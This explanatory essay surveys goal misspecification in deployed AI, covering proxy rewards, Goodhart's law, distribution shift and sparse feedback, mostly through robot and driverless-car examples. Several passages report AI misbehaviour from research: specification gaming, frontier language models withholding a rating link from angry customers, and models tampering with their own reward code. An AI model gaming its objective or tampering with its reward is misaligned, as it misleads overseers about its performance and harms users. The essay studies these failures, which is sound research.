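# Goal misspecification in real-world deployment: distribution shift, sparse feedback and unanticipated environments

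## What goal misspecification is and how deployment differs from a test

Goal misspecification is a mismatch between the objective designers give an AI system and what they and the people it affects want from it, when that mismatch can lead to unwanted behaviour. Designers seldom have a complete formula for what they want, so they write down something close to it, such as a score, a set of rules or an instruction, and build a system that pursues that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives another common name for the problem, "outer alignment" failure.

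A gap between the written objective and the intended one can stay harmless for a long time, because in most situations the same behaviour satisfies both. Many researchers expect the gap to matter more once a system moves from controlled tests to ordinary use. Checking this requires distinguishing a bad objective from faulty perception, and stating beforehand what evidence would refute the expectation.

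### Rewards, costs and proxies

In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each step, and training adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected total. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain the related terms in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rewards a policy collects on one run add up to its return, and its score is its average return over the situations it may start from. Engineers who plan robot motions usually work with a cost function instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The score ranks policies from worse to better. A different score will usually rank them differently, so even a perfect optimiser will choose a bad policy if the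 score ranks that policy highest.

The true objective is what the designers and the people affected want the system to achieve. The proxy objective is the reward, cost function, rule or instruction that the system is given instead. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, say the usual reason for using a proxy is that real tasks have many conflicting requirements, so designers choose something easier to measure or optimise. For example, a recommender system should leave its users better off, but engineers can measure clicks more easily than wellbeing.

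A hypothetical robot carries parcels around an office building. Its designers want it to deliver them promptly without harming anyone or anything on the way. They write a reward function that gives 100 points for each delivery, minus 1 point for each second it takes and 20 points for each collision with anything on a list. The list contains walls, doors, desks, chairs and people, but not vases.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the vase example. An agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the agent could damage many other things, from electrical sockets to the walls of the room, and listing them all may not be feasible. Whatever the reward function leaves out has no effect on the reward, so the office robot can drive through a vase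 without penalty and save the two seconds it would take to drive round it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that a learning proxy fixes both how to score an error and which situations to average the score over, so the reward formula is only part of it. Their example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, people drift a little to the left or right, and a model can slightly improve its average score by predicting that drift well. If this model is also worse at rare hazards, it can still beat a safer model on the average because hazards seldom occur. Better optimisation would not help, because the proxy ranks the less safe model higher.

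### Wrong weights, wrong concept, too narrow a measure

Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards for their simulation experiments and grouped them into three types, which they illustrate with examples from road traffic. All three are easy to produce with the office robot.

In misweighting, the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Suppose the robot can cross a busy lobby in 60 seconds, bumping into a person on one trip in ten, or take a back route in 75 seconds and touch nobody. The lobby earns 100 − 60 − 0.1 × 20 = 38 points on average and the back route earns 25, so the robot crosses the lobby. It would prefer the back route only if the collision penalty exceeded 150 points. Designers who would gladly wait three minutes to spare someone a bump have therefore set the penalty far too low, but the mistake is hard to notice because 20 doesn't look wrong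 by itself.

An ontological misspecification uses the wrong measurement for the right concept. Suppose the designers want prompt delivery but reward the robot's average speed instead of penalising the time it takes. A direct route of 40 metres at 0.8 metres per second takes 50 seconds. A loop of 120 metres through empty corridors at 1.5 metres per second takes 80. The robot takes the loop because it scores better, and the parcel arrives 30 seconds later. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a real experiment of this kind, in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Behaviour that scores well on the proxy but fails the true objective is called reward hacking, or specification gaming.

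Scope misspecification means measuring the right thing over too small a domain. A city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The office robot's goal has the same fault if the building registers collisions only on floors with cameras. The robot's list of obstacles has a similar fault because it covers only some of the objects the robot could hit.

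The forms overlap. The missing vase can be described as a gap in scope or as a weight of zero, and Pan and colleagues themselves classify a pandemic-control reward that ignores political cost as ontological. The labels are still useful because they suggest different repairs: changing a weight, replacing a measurement, or extending the reward's scope.

### What changes when people start using the system

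Suppose the engineers tested the robot a few hundred times in a hall where they had arranged the furniture themselves, and then a hospital bought it.

Distribution shift means that situations occur more or less often in deployment than they did in training or testing. The robot met a moving trolley on one run in a hundred in the hall, but it meets one on one run in three on a ward. For a system that predicts an answer y from an input x, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the shift as P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y). This includes cases where the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. For example, an empty wheelchair was just furniture in the hall, but on the ward somebody may be about to sit in it. A system can also cause a shift by its own behaviour, for example if nurses learn to avoid the robot's corridor and crowd into the next one.

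An unanticipated environment is a kind of situation that the designers did not consider when they wrote the objective, such as a drip line trailing across the floor. Designers can account for more trolleys by improving the numbers in the objective, but it has no entry for the drip line. Krakovna and colleagues trace many failures to such assumptions, "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Their example is a traffic optimiser whose designers assumed that the routing infrastructure had no security holes.

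Feedback is sparse when information about true success arrives rarely, late or only for some outcomes. The robot's log records every second and every listed collision, but it records the drip line that came loose only if a nurse works out what happened and reports it. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the designer may be able to judge success case by case but cannot practically do so often. The textbook section *Social Impact* notes that nobody wants to go on evaluating a deployed robot all day. Knox and colleagues describe a related difficulty in driving, where much of the value of a trip becomes clear only at its end. This tempts designers to use reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning.

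Some deployed systems keep receiving a reward signal, and *Position* (2026) argues that operators waste it when they don't let the system keep learning. How much this helps depends on what the signal measures. For example, a robot that keeps learning from its written reward in the hospital will learn to cross drip lines faster.

### Two claims about deployment

The idea that deployment amplifies misspecification conflates a claim about frequency with a claim about severity. A distinguishing case is a situation in which pursuing the proxy objective leads to different behaviour from pursuing the true objective. If a share p of runs are distinguishing cases, and the system's behaviour in them falls short on the true objective by an average of c, then the average shortfall per run due to misspecification is p × c. Safety engineers split risk in the same way. For road vehicles, ISO (2022), the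 international standards body, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The frequency claim is that p is higher in deployment than in testing, so errors surface more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes this with a share α of distinguishing situations in training and a larger share β in deployment. The dangerous combination is α near zero and β near one, because training then gives almost no sign of a problem that appears throughout deployment. Whether real deployments fit this definition has to be measured.

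The most direct evidence against the frequency claim would be a count showing that distinguishing cases turn up no more often per run or per mile in deployment than in testing. Comparing total incidents would be misleading, because a fleet that drives a thousand times as far as its test cars will have more incidents even at the same rate. The rate could be lower in deployment, since test designers can include many hazards that are rare in life, and operators can restrict a system's operating scope (the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which it is approved). A large shift also doesn't necessarily mean more failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that what matters is which features changed and whether the system's safety depends on them.

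Researchers also find these errors in tests when they look for them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, on eight tasks, each with a loophole. In one, a customer-service agent had to share a link that let customers rate it, and the paper measured gaming by how much more often the agent withheld the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. Every frontier model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the tasks. Because the researchers built the loopholes on purpose, these rates do not show how often models encounter loopholes in ordinary use.

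The claim about harm is that c is higher in deployment. This is trivially true if the test is a simulation, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. The version worth testing is that the same error does more damage in use than in a realistic supervised trial, because it goes on longer before anyone stops it or because many copies of the system make it at once. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point when they called growing autonomy "a possible amplifier". They argued that a system that only makes recommendations has limited scope for harm, while one that controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot correct. They expected this but did not measure it. Records would count against the claim if they showed that errors in service were minor, or that operators caught and repaired them as fast as test engineers would.

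### Telling a bad objective from other failures

We can use this evidence only if we can tell whether the objective was at fault in a given case. The objective was misspecified if a system that perceived perfectly and pursued the written objective perfectly would still have done the wrong thing. This test goes back to Amodei and colleagues, who define a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

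Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, carries out the test in a setting small enough for exact calculation. An agent on a five-by-five grid starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite one. It loses 0.1 points for each step before the last, and every reward shrinks by 5 per cent for each step of delay. The grid also has pits, which end the episode. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5, and the trained agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. The best policy under the changed reward still goes to the goal, although the result looks like reward hacking. The eight-step route to the goal is worth 6.38 points from the start, while the four-step route to a pit with reward R is worth about 0.857R − 0.285, or 4.0 when R is 5. The agent failed to find the better route because the pit was closer and ended each episode too early.

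The two routes are worth the same at R = 7.774. When Jueng raised the pit reward to +20, the pit became worth 16.86 points, and all ten runs again ended there, this time because the agent had correctly learned a bad objective. Behaviour alone does not distinguish the two cases, and Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 result as reward hacking. The +5 edit still contributed to the failure, because it drew the agent to the pit. A reward can be sound at its optimum and still be hard to learn from, which the test classifies as a failure of learning.

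The same broken vase can have four different causes in the office building:

| What happened | Would perfect perception and perfect pursuit still have broken the vase? | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list had no vases on it. The robot detected the vase and drove straight on. | Yes | Goal misspecification |
| The list included vases, but the camera missed this one because it was glass. | No | Capability failure |
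| The list included vases. In training they always stood against the wall, and the robot learned to keep to the middle of the corridor. This one stood in the middle. | No | Goal misgeneralisation |
| The list included vases and the planner ordered a stop. The message never reached the motors. | No | Software defect |

Goal misgeneralisation, in the third row, means learning a wrong goal from a correct reward because both led to the same behaviour in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with a capability failure in the same agent. The agent was trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that it could follow. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck,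 which was the capability failure. An agent that perfectly pursued the reward would have stopped following the new bot after the first penalties, so the reward was not at fault.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a quick check for distinguishing misspecification from misgeneralisation. When a system behaves badly, it scores high on its reward if the reward was misspecified and low if the system misgeneralised. They add that the two can produce similar failures when a designer picks a proxy that works in training but fails elsewhere.

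Car makers draw a similar distinction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) leaves ordinary hardware and software faults to a companion standard, ISO 26262, and divides the remaining hazards into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. An emergency brake that fires because the car mistook a road sign for a vehicle has a performance insufficiency. A car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it has an insufficiency of specification. A typing error in the objective is a borderline case. If a programmer enters a penalty of 2 instead of 20, the cause is a coding mistake, but under the test this counts as misspecification because the system will optimize the wrong objective.

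Real failures are often mixtures. The uncommon road sign is an example, because the gap in the specification is also why the car cannot process the sign. Similarly, if vases are missing from the robot's list, its engineers may never have trained the camera to recognise them. Protecting the vase would then require both adding it to the list, so that hitting it is penalised, and training the camera to see it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a case from language models. Training that left room for minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally led models to tamper with the code for their own reward. In that case, the models generalised badly from a reward that was already flawed.

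The test also requires someone to know the written objective, which is easy on Jueng's grid but harder almost everywhere else. Even for published research on self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues typically needed detailed correspondence with the researchers to establish the exact reward function. With a commercial driverless taxi, outsiders can usually see what the car did but not the cost function its planner used, so they have to infer whether the objective was misspecified.

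## Theory: why an objective that passes testing can fail elsewhere

A test can distinguish two objectives only if they lead to different behaviour in at least one test situation. For example, the office robot's reward could include a penalty for breaking vases or omit it. In a hall with no vases, every run earns the same number of points under both versions, so testing there cannot reveal which one the engineers installed. The difference starts to matter when the robot moves somewhere with vases.

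### Objectives that agree in testing

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy objective is also optimal for the true objective. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable score on the true objective. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of C-distinguishing situations rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other situations are non-distinguishing.

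Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, each distinguishing case lowers the score by 0.4, and such cases rise from 0.1% of runs in the hall to 5% of runs on the ward. The average loss per run then rises from 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 to 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. This is a fiftyfold increase, even though the robot, its reward and the loss from each mistake have not changed. The engineers could easily have missed the error, since a few hundred runs in the hall would probably include no distinguishing case.

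The paper's first theorem covers training that may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy throughout deployment and loses more than βC there on average. A policy that follows the proxy can lose nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With the numbers above, training to within 0.01 of the best score allows a policy that loses about 0.02 in deployment. Whether training would end at such a policy depends on which policies the learning algorithm tends to find, and the paper does not model this.

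The theorem also assumes that the training reward is correct, so that any distinguishing case that comes up pushes the system towards the true objective. A misspecified reward removes this protection. If the reward has no vase penalty, the robot can break a vase on every training run and training will never correct it, so a person has to notice the broken vases.

A proxy can pass a very thorough test and still rank a catastrophe highest. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a test much better than any real one. It compares the proxy with the true objective across every possible state of the world and rejects the proxy if they disagree too often. In their example, an AI system controls a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which it can leave in four settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and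 the last one is a crash. A proxy could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a 1, ranking it highest. The number of settings doubles with each extra switch, so 20 switches have 1,048,576 settings, and a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still rank a crash highest. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, only a test that demands complete agreement excludes every proxy that ranks a catastrophe highest. In a continuous world, any tolerance for disagreement lets some of them through.

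The test fails because it measures average agreement, whereas a strong optimiser picks the highest-scoring state, however unusual. The continuous proof relies on proxies that follow the true objective almost everywhere but have a thin spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues say that this construction is not particularly natural and that they have proved only that such proxies exist. Estimating how often training produces one would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model does not include.

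### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it. Different features of deployment trigger each one.

Regressional Goodhart is an effect of noise. Suppose a hospital tests many robots and buys the one with the highest score. If the score is the sum of quality and luck, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. When quality and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a robot that scores three points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. The winner will usually perform worse than its score suggests, even if the hospital is exactly like the test hall, and the expected shortfall grows with the number of robots tested. The top scorer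 is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because a designer who knows how noisy a score is can discount it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks the goal over an ordinary range but not outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage. Distribution shift and unanticipated environments can both cause this by taking a system outside the tested range. A more capable optimiser can also leave that range even if its surroundings stay the same. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the equivalent in language models, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score once outputs leave the range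 in which the reward was reliable.

Causal Goodhart happens when acting on a system changes the relationship that made the proxy useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who picks windmill sites using measured wind speeds. Many windmills in one area can slow the wind enough to make the measurements useless. A trial with a single windmill would not reveal this problem, which arises when windmills are deployed at scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with written answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned reward may increase with length, and selecting for that reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

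Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Engineers who test a robot usually have nothing to gain from exploiting it, but some of the people who encounter it in a hospital might. For instance, staff who learn that it always gives way can keep pushing past it. The system being trained may also manipulate its own proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excludes this case because the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt it, and warns that its results may not hold for stronger models.

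The damage from heavy optimisation depends on how large the proxy's rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, where extra optimisation is useless, from a strong version, where it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If huge errors are much more common than huge successes, the top scores will mostly be errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimisation remains useful if huge successes are more common. It is hard to tell which case applies to a given system because testers hardly ever see events in the tail.

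### Why true reward rises and then falls

In reinforcement learning, training on a proxy often improves performance on the true objective for a while and then makes it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this solid, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions differ. If the angle is zero, they rank every policy identically.

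A simplified version with two variables shows why the reward falls. Let x be the effort the robot puts into hurrying and y the effort it puts into giving way to people. Neither can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 4. The true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is x alone, so the angle between their gradients is about 63 degrees. The robot starts at x = 1 and y = 1, where the true score is 3.

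Training first raises x without changing y, because the robot has effort to spare. The true score rises to 5 at x = 3 and y = 1, where the robot reaches the boundary. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y, and each unit shifted from y to x adds one point to the true score and takes away two. The proxy reaches its maximum at x = 4 and y = 0, where the true score has fallen to 4. If the proxy were x + 1.5y instead, about 7 degrees from the true objective, training would move along the boundary in the opposite direction and end at the true optimum of 8.

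Karwowski and colleagues keep the environment fixed, but their picture also suggests how a proxy can pass a test and fail later, because the environment determines where the boundaries are. If the hall is so short that x cannot exceed 3, training stops at x = 3 and y = 1, and the true score never falls. The hospital's long corridors remove that limit, so a robot that continues training there will reach x = 4.

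They also measured how often the fall occurs in simulation, using small grid mazes, randomly generated environments and branching trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The figure for real systems could be quite different, because these were random proxies in toy worlds and human designers choose their proxies with some care.

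### Objectives that leave something out

The proxy in the two-quantity example omitted y. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such omissions in general. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on shared resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

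Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute further, spend the freed resources on an included one and score higher. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited evaluation must under-invest in the qualities the evaluation omits.

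Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the true objective is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure.

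Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and wellbeing start at 6.8 each, and the floors are zero. The total is 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and diversity and wellbeing at zero. A team that stopped checking when the total reached 20 would conclude that the proxy worked well.

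A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is compactness, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. This second condition matters for deployment because test environments tend to limit how far attributes can fall. For example, a robot that neglects everything except speed can't do much damage in a test hall with foam vases and no patients.

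Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. In one of his examples, the true objective is x + y and the proxy is x, with x and y limited by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither below zero. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true score of about 4.25. This is a loss if the system started at x = y = 3 (a score of 6), but a small gain if it started at x = y = 2 (a score of 4). Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not by itself establish that anyone ends up worse off. The condition also excludes any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get, although maximising a proxy can do harm in those cases too. In another of Neth's examples, the proxy leaves out something people value but still reaches its maximum at the same point as the true objective.

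Adding the missing attributes does not necessarily fix the objective, because the designers also have to get the trade-offs right. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent whose proxy rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such proxies are highest when the agent buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. In their model, an outcome is efficient if improving any attribute would require worsening another. A proxy with all the right attributes can lead to an outcome of a given badness if and only if some efficient outcome is that bad.

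### Why designers cannot write down every case

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would set out the right incentives for every possible circumstance. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably do not intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

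People leave gaps like these in contracts because they cannot think of everything, because drafting more terms takes time and money, and because no court could verify certain terms. Reward designers also have limited foresight and time, and no known method can get a system to learn certain rewards. Parties may also leave gaps deliberately and expect to renegotiate when they know more, much as a company may release a system and plan to revise its reward later.

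When a human contract doesn't cover an event such as a hurricane, law and custom supply the missing term. A robot that only optimises its written reward has no such support, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on systems that could use these outside norms to fill gaps. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. That seems right, but people trade under incomplete contracts every day without disaster, so the argument does not show that a typical gap does much harm.

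In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to quantify how much designers would have to specify for a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. For the agent to behave safely, this objective must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true objective. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D, a measure of distance between probability distributions, grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes in case some were unattainable.

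Those figures depend heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale, pursuing an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.01 to people, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, whereas learning systems are useful largely because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues show that the problem remains under one extreme form of generalisation, and they leave other forms to future work. They also acknowledge that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign.

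### From possible failures to frequent ones

These results do not establish how often deployed systems fail. The definition of a proxy-distinguishing shift assumes that β is larger than α, which need not hold in practice. The omitted-attributes theorem is stronger in that the loss is certain when its conditions hold. But those conditions include a fixed objective and a system that optimises it to the limit, and operators can avoid both.

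The theory is more useful for identifying what to measure. To estimate the damage from a particular proxy, one would want to know the share of cases that distinguish it from the intended objective before and after release, how far the attributes it omits can fall, and how hard the system optimises it.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues propose a strict standard, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true objective. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the robot simply chooses a set of rooms to clean, a reward of one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic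 above cleaning the other two rooms.

Few proxies meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives scores all policies equally. Useful exceptions can exist when the system chooses from a finite list of policies. However, the standard is probably too strict. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though nobody expects training to find that policy.

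Another option is to limit how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about the true objective is enough for some proxy to do better than acting without information, provided the agent optimises it only moderately. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop training, which requires knowing the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training ends once the proxy's gain per unit of policy change is too small to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates the angle. The angle also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so an estimate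 from the hall may be wrong for the hospital.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find two other ways to make an incomplete proxy safe in their model. One is to stop the system from changing any attribute that the proxy omits, which is difficult when nobody has a list of those attributes. The other is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. These revisions guarantee improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided that the system does not waste resources, people can see the current state of the world, and the system changes the world slowly enough for them to revise the proxy in time.

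## Theory: why rare and late feedback lets errors persist

People can revise a faulty proxy only after they learn that it is failing. They may not learn this if the failure is too rare to turn up in tests, if its consequences arrive late, if nobody records them, or if the feedback is wrong. The hospital's delivery robot could have all four problems. It might pull out a drip line once in several thousand trips, or carry an infection between wards that shows up ten days later. A nurse might reattach a loose line without reporting it. A delivery might get a high survey rating because it was quick, even though the robot frightened a patient on the way. More testing would help detect the rare failure but would not correct the misleading survey.

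### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the robot fails on a share p of its runs and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A clean record is hard to reconcile with a large p, and the usual cut-off is the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. For example, 300 runs without a failure in the test hall give an upper bound of about 1%. A hospital whose robots make 2,000 trips a day could still have 20 failures a day without contradicting the test results.

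Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They calculated how far the cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. This is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

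Regulators ask for much less. Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles at each phase of testing for light vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The testing rules require 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before a manufacturer can apply to test without one. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* then requires 50,000 driverless miles before the manufacturer can apply to deploy driverless cars. The figure for low-speed vehicles is 10,000.

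Suppose a car's objective contains an error that surfaces once per million miles on average. The chance that it surfaces in 50,000 miles is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%, and over both 50,000-mile phases it is about 10%. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter it about twice a week. Even 50,000 miles without an error shows only that the rate is probably below about 60 per million miles. The DMV also requires applicants to describe a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and to report hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Hard braking and immobilisations presumably happen much more often than crashes, so 50,000 miles can reveal something about them.

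All of these bounds assume a constant failure rate. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who accepts RAND's conclusion but notes that the inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A bound established in the test hall therefore may not hold on the ward. Strictly speaking, the count must also restart after a software update.

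With language models, the gap between testing and use can be even larger. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts has about a 99% chance of including no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion prompts would include about a hundred.

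Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests that contain none. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted output, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and its forecasts can be badly wrong if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt missing from the test. On toxic prompts from real users, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models they tried. It also requires someone to define the failure in advance, so it would not have helped in the vase example, where nobody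 had thought of the vase.

In these examples, the failure rate per mile or per prompt is the same before and after release. They explain why an error with a constant rate often first appears after release, but they are not evidence that distinguishing cases become more frequent in deployment.

### Outcomes that are late, missing or wrong

If an outcome arrives late, the system can repeat a mistake many times before anyone learns of the first one. If a fleet makes two errors a week and each takes eight weeks to show, it will have made about 16 by the time the first is discovered.

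*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes health apps that learn when to send people prompts on their phones. These apps have few chances to learn from each person, and someone who finds the prompts annoying may delete the app. Society and health technology also change within a few years, so an outcome that takes a year to measure may describe conditions that no longer exist.

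The rule of three gives a weaker bound when some failures go unrecorded. If people record only a share r of failures, n runs with no recorded failure bound the rate of recorded failures, r × p, at 3/n, so the bound on the true failure rate p is 3/(rn). If nurses report one loose drip line in ten, 300 runs without a report are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%, rather than the 1% that full reporting would imply. If r is zero, no amount of operation will reveal the problem. This is especially likely with misspecified objectives, because a designer who did not think to penalise an outcome probably did not think to log it either.

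Traffic records miss many crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that including unreported crashes would raise the human crash rate from 190 per 100 million miles to 382. If a driverless fleet logs every scrape, comparing it with the lower figure will make it look worse than it is. For AI systems, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) attributes 10% of the incidents it classifies to faults in measurement, such as test queries that do not resemble real ones. The true share may well be higher, because these failures set off no alert and users' complaints seldom point to them.

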